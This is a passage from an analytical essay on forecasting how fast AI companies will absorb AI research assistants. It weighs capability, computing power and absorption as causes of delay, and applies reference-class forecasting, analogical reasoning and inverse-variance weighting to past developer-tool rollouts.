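| Agents that draw wrong conclusions | Capability | Better models |
| Experiments waiting for chips | Neither | More chips or cheaper experiments |

The most direct test would be for a company to keep some teams on one model for six months, with the same computing power, while other teams moved to new models. If the teams on the old model kept getting more research done, they would be learning to use it better, and absorption would explain part of the delay. If only the other teams improved, capability would be the better explanation. No company has published such a test, and a company racing its rivals would be reluctant to keep any team on an older model.

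The available evidence on coding points more towards Claude's capability than staff experience. Anthropic's output of code rose faster at the two points when Claude gained a new ability. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Staff were gaining experience over the same period, which may explain some of the rise, but experience alone would rarely produce such a large change so fast.

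The result from Kirgis and colleagues is more informative about research judgement because the agents worked outside any company, where no review queue or colleagues' old habits could slow them down. Slow absorption therefore can't explain why they completed the engineering but failed to answer the questions. Better instructions might have helped, so the models' limitations may not be the only cause.

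Agents needed human help in over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI could learn more from its records of that help. Granting access to a system or explaining an unwritten rule deals with an absorption problem, whereas telling the agent that its result is an artefact makes up for a lack of capability. If OpenAI sorted the interventions this way and repeated the count after each new model, it could see which kind was disappearing and why.

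Cunningham and colleagues propose an easy way for a company to find out how much computing power matters: ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers adds little unless computing power doubles too, agents that act like extra researchers won't add much either, however well the company has absorbed them.

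On present evidence, limits on capability and computing power probably explain more of the missing speed-up than slow absorption does. Code review is the clearest exception. Measurements from the second half of 2026 will be harder to interpret, because the pauses and security restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic could slow research independently of these three factors.

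## How much should the earlier tools count in a forecast?

A forecaster can estimate when AI companies will absorb AI research assistants from the rollouts of earlier developer tools and from the AI companies' own figures. Most of the earlier rollouts are complete but involved different tools, while the companies' figures cover only the first part of the research assistants' rollout. How much weight to give each depends on why past cases help a forecast at all and which ones are similar enough to use.

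### Why forecasters look at past cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team finished the book eight years later and that nobody ever used it.

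Fox already knew about the other teams when he made his estimate, yet it was as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call a forecast based on the details of a plan the "inside view". The "outside view" starts from what happened in similar cases.

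Kahneman thinks Fox's second answer was accurate by luck, and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. The general argument for the method is better. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) points out that a building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong, and that people underestimate how quickly small risks add up. If a project faces ten independent obstacles, each with a 7% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 52%. Past cases include the effects of such obstacles even if nobody can list them in advance.

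Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a formal version called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for comparison, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. The method suits railways well because planners have records of many finished ones. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast.

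The second step can't be done for developer tools, because the earlier evidence covers about half a dozen rollouts with no common measure of absorption, which leaves no distribution in which to place an AI company. Flyvbjerg says that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, would call the comparison an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, since it can have fewer cases and weaker similarities. He complains that people often give looser kinds of reasoning the credibility of reference class forecasting. The claim that developer tools take years has this problem, because it sounds like a statistic but is based on a few histories.

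Even with plenty of data, a forecaster has to choose the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting sales of a new book, who could compare the book with others by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but may be too mixed to be informative. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one could easily sell better or worse than any of them.

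Choosing which past cases to base a forecast on is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises in versions of all the main theories of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual prediction. A forecast about a handful of AI companies is close to an individual prediction, so the forecaster has to justify the choice of class.

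### Which similarities matter?

The number of features AI research assistants share with an earlier tool doesn't show how much that tool should count in a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates why by comparing swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length do too.

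The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that an analogy works only if the features the two cases share are clearly connected to the outcome in the old case, and nothing known about the new case breaks that connection. Bartha also separates critical features from secondary ones, as Easwaran explains in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*. A known difference in a critical feature defeats the analogy, while a difference in a secondary feature only weakens it.

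Most Google engineers ignored FindBugs because its warnings came at a bad moment and they had stopped trusting them. Its relevance to coding agents therefore depends on whether agents also give people more to check than they can trust, not on the fact that both tools read code. The growing load on code reviewers suggests that agents do. CASE tools are a worse match because some of them forced staff to learn a new method of designing software. Agents don't, so that part of the delay doesn't apply to them, however many other features the tools share.

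A closer resemblance between two cases can weaken an argument from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that Mars may have supported life because microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today. AI companies likewise resemble Google in having skilled tool teams and many automatic checks. Those features helped Google get static analysis into use, so the resemblance is no reason to expect a long delay.

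According to Easwaran, Bartha thinks an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but can never give it much support. If so, the earlier tools are a good reason to take a delay of several years seriously, but a weak reason to believe the delay will last any particular number of months.

### Five candidate classes

The table compares five classes that a forecaster might use. The figures come from the rollout evidence discussed earlier, except the entry for new staff, which is only a rough assumption.

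| Class | What it implies | Stage it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house developer tools | Fast adoption once the tool fits the workflow, perhaps after years of looking for that fit | Adoption and some absorption | Few cases, mostly described by the tools' builders |
| AI code completion | A small gain at first (about 10% more releases), then little growth | Early absorption | Requires much less reorganisation than agents do |
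| Coding agents in ordinary companies | Adoption in under a year, with 24–46% more merged pull requests | Adoption and early absorption | Product work, not research |
| Agents already used inside AI companies | Adoption in about 6–14 months at OpenAI and Anthropic, and three years at Google | Adoption | Companies report their own figures, and the rollouts are unfinished |
| New staff | Useful work within weeks or months | Early absorption | No company has hired on this scale |

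The last class applies only if an agent works as a colleague. Companies already know how to take on new employees. They give them access, a small first task and someone to ask for help, and check less of their work as they prove reliable. If agents fit into the same routines, companies have much less to work out, and absorption could take only months.

The comparison fails when there are as many agents as Ball predicted. A company that hired a hundred people for every existing employee would surely need years to reorganise, and its managers would be overwhelmed long before then. Agents do have the advantage that one set of written instructions can serve every copy, so they don't each have to learn the job separately as new employees do.

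The five classes mostly cover different stages, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Agents already used inside AI companies are the best class for forecasting adoption, because they show how the same companies took up earlier tools. No class is as good for forecasting absorption. In-house tools come closest to showing a finished rollout, while the coding agents used at ordinary companies are the most similar to AI research assistants.

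Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing cases that look too different by changing the quantity being forecast. Comparing the development costs of two unrelated products makes little sense, but a forecaster can compare how far each went over budget. For developer tools, the forecaster could measure the time between routine use and a visible gain in output instead of the length of the whole rollout. At the company with the doubling target, developers merged more code from the month they started using AI. If research output takes much longer than that to rise after routine use begins, the cause is probably something other than unfamiliarity with the tool.

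### Combining past cases with early evidence

Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the average of the class and moving towards the expert's own estimate only as far as experts' past accuracy justifies:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{average} + \rho \times (\text{estimate} - \text{average}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, $\rho$ is roughly $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. The forecast is then $4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$ copies.

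Nobody has a record of predictions about absorption at AI companies from which to estimate $\rho$. An alternative is to weight each source of evidence by how uncertain it is. If past cases suggest a delay of $T_p$ months and early evidence suggests $T_e$, the combined estimate $T$ is given by

$$\ln T = w \ln T_p + (1-w)\ln T_e, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_e^2}.$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two estimates on the logarithmic scale. Logarithms suit durations because errors tend to be proportional. If the estimate is 24 months, the actual duration might as easily be 12 months as 48. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance ($\sigma^2$) gives the smallest expected squared error if neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent.

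Assume that past cases suggest 48 months and early evidence suggests 12. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Assumed uncertainty | Weight on past cases | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 24 months |
| Early evidence has twice the standard deviation | 80% | About 36 months |
| Past cases have twice the standard deviation | 20% | About 16 months |

When the 12-month and 48-month estimates are equally uncertain, the combined estimate is their geometric mean, 24 months, which is twice 12 and half of 48. Their ordinary average would be 30. If one estimate's standard deviation is double the other's, its variance is four times as large, so the other estimate gets four times the weight.

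Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who average the results of several methods using weights chosen by intuition. His criticism still partly applies to this formula, because someone has to choose the standard deviations. But the formula does show how much that choice affects the forecast. In this example, the answer changes from 16 months to 36 depending on which evidence is considered more reliable.

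The formula also shows when averaging is a mistake. If each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, a gap between 12 and 48 months is not surprising, and the combined estimate is 24 months, with a range of about 15 to 39 at one standard deviation. But if the forecaster believes each estimate is accurate to within about 30%, the gap is far too large to be chance. Most likely the two numbers measure different things, such as adoption at AI companies and absorption at earlier ones, and their average would not be a forecast of either.

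People usually set such ranges too narrowly. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. A forecaster who understates both standard deviations by the same factor still gets 24 months but is too confident in it. Understating only one shifts the estimate.

### What a difference does to the estimate

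A difference between AI companies and earlier ones should change the estimate from past cases only if we know whether it speeds up or slows down adoption. If agents halve a year of integration work, as in the earlier example, the estimate from past cases falls by six months, to 42 months. With equal weights, the combined estimate then falls from 24 months to about 22.

Other differences could speed up or slow down adoption. Research code, for example, is often newer than product code but has fewer tests. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the forecaster should keep the 48-month estimate and widen the range around it.

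Widening the range for past cases can still change the combined estimate, because it gives them less weight. Doubling their standard deviation lowers the estimate from 24 months to 16, a much bigger change than halving integration produces. The lower estimate is reasonable if the early evidence already comes from research code. If that evidence comes mostly from product code, it is open to the same doubt as the past cases, and the combined estimate stays near 24 months with a wider range. AI companies can therefore be unusual in many ways that give no reason to expect fast absorption.

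Details about a case also narrow a forecast less than people expect. Kahneman and Tversky show that, under standard assumptions, the range for one case is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as wide as the range for its class. If $\rho$ is 0.4, everything the expert knows about the case narrows the range by only 8%.

### Counting one advantage three times

The three advantages that critics claim for AI companies (in-house tools, adaptable agents and the race) may all shorten the same delay. Suppose a tool team at an AI company writes a guide to the training code for its agents, and the guide cuts integration from 12 months to six. The team knows what to include because it works beside the researchers, the agents can use the guide because they read plain English, and managers funded it because of the race. A forecaster who credits each advantage with six months would count the same saving three times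 and subtract 18 months from a 12-month delay.

The error grows if the forecaster applies each discount to the whole delay. For example, halving 48 months three times leaves six months. It is safer to list the causes of the delay and estimate how much of each would remain with all three advantages in place. The numbers below are again assumptions, but they reflect the evidence that agents help more with learning and integration than with workflow and trust.

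| Cause | Months in past cases | Months left at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 12 | 3 |
| Integration | 12 | 6 |
| Workflow | 12 | 9 |
| Trust | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 48 | 30 |

Combining 30 months with the early evidence at equal weights gives about 19 months. Adding up the rows assumes the delays came one after another. If some engineers were learning the tool while others were integrating it, removing one of those delays would save less time.

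Forecasters can double count in two more ways. Past cases already include whatever Google, Facebook and Microsoft gained from building tools and having rivals, and early evidence from AI companies already reflects all three advantages. Forecasters should therefore adjust the estimate from past cases before combining it with the early evidence, and shouldn't discount the combined figure again.

### Should a forecaster drop the class altogether?

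The strongest reason to include the earlier tools in a forecast is that people in the middle of a project are poor judges of how it will go. Kahneman and Tversky note that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it can hide the relevance of past cases, and staff at AI companies have a lot of both. Early evidence is also least informative about the later stages, where earlier rollouts stalled. Someone who looked only at the sales of CASE tools, or at the hundreds of bugs FindBugs found at first, would have forecast success.

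The wider history of technology supports the same conclusion. Second Thoughts recalls grand claims about the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. All four technologies changed the world, but at the pace of a normal technology. The Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers were also hyped and have mostly fizzled so far. Newman, who wrote the essay, doesn't remember any of these technologies feeling as big as AI, though he admits his memory may be unreliable.

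Kahneman and Tversky accept that a forecaster who always stays close to past cases will never foresee an exception, but they argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many other cases as exceptional. Their argument is strongest for someone like a publisher, who makes many forecasts and is harmed by every false alarm. Someone who cares mainly about this one forecast may want to prepare for fast automation even while expecting slow absorption, if missing it would do them far more harm than preparing needlessly.

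The best argument for leaving the earlier tools out of the forecast is that an AI research assistant can help remove the causes of delay in its own adoption. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* argues that an AI company has unusual power to speed up its own research, because it knows what is holding that research up and can train models for those tasks. It can also record what its researchers do and train models to copy them, and each gain in productivity helps the company make the next one. FindBugs couldn't be trained to review the fixes that its warnings called for. If AI research assistants can take over each new bottleneck as it appears, the length of earlier rollouts reflects the time people took to do work they no longer have to do. In Bartha's terms, that would be a critical difference, and the analogy would fail however many similarities there were.

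The essay offers no adoption data to support this, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents have begun to take over technical support and some code review, but human review is still a bottleneck at Anthropic, and agents have done poorly on open-ended research questions.

Past cases lose weight as better evidence arrives, so a forecaster doesn't have to settle their weight in advance. If the early evidence kept pointing to 12 months and its standard deviation fell to a third of that for past cases, past cases would get a weight of only 10% and the combined estimate would be about 14 months. Something like this has already happened for adoption, and a forecaster can now estimate how many of OpenAI's engineers will use Codex without the history of FindBugs. The same shift for absorption would require repeated measurements of research output with computing power held constant, and no AI company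 has published any.
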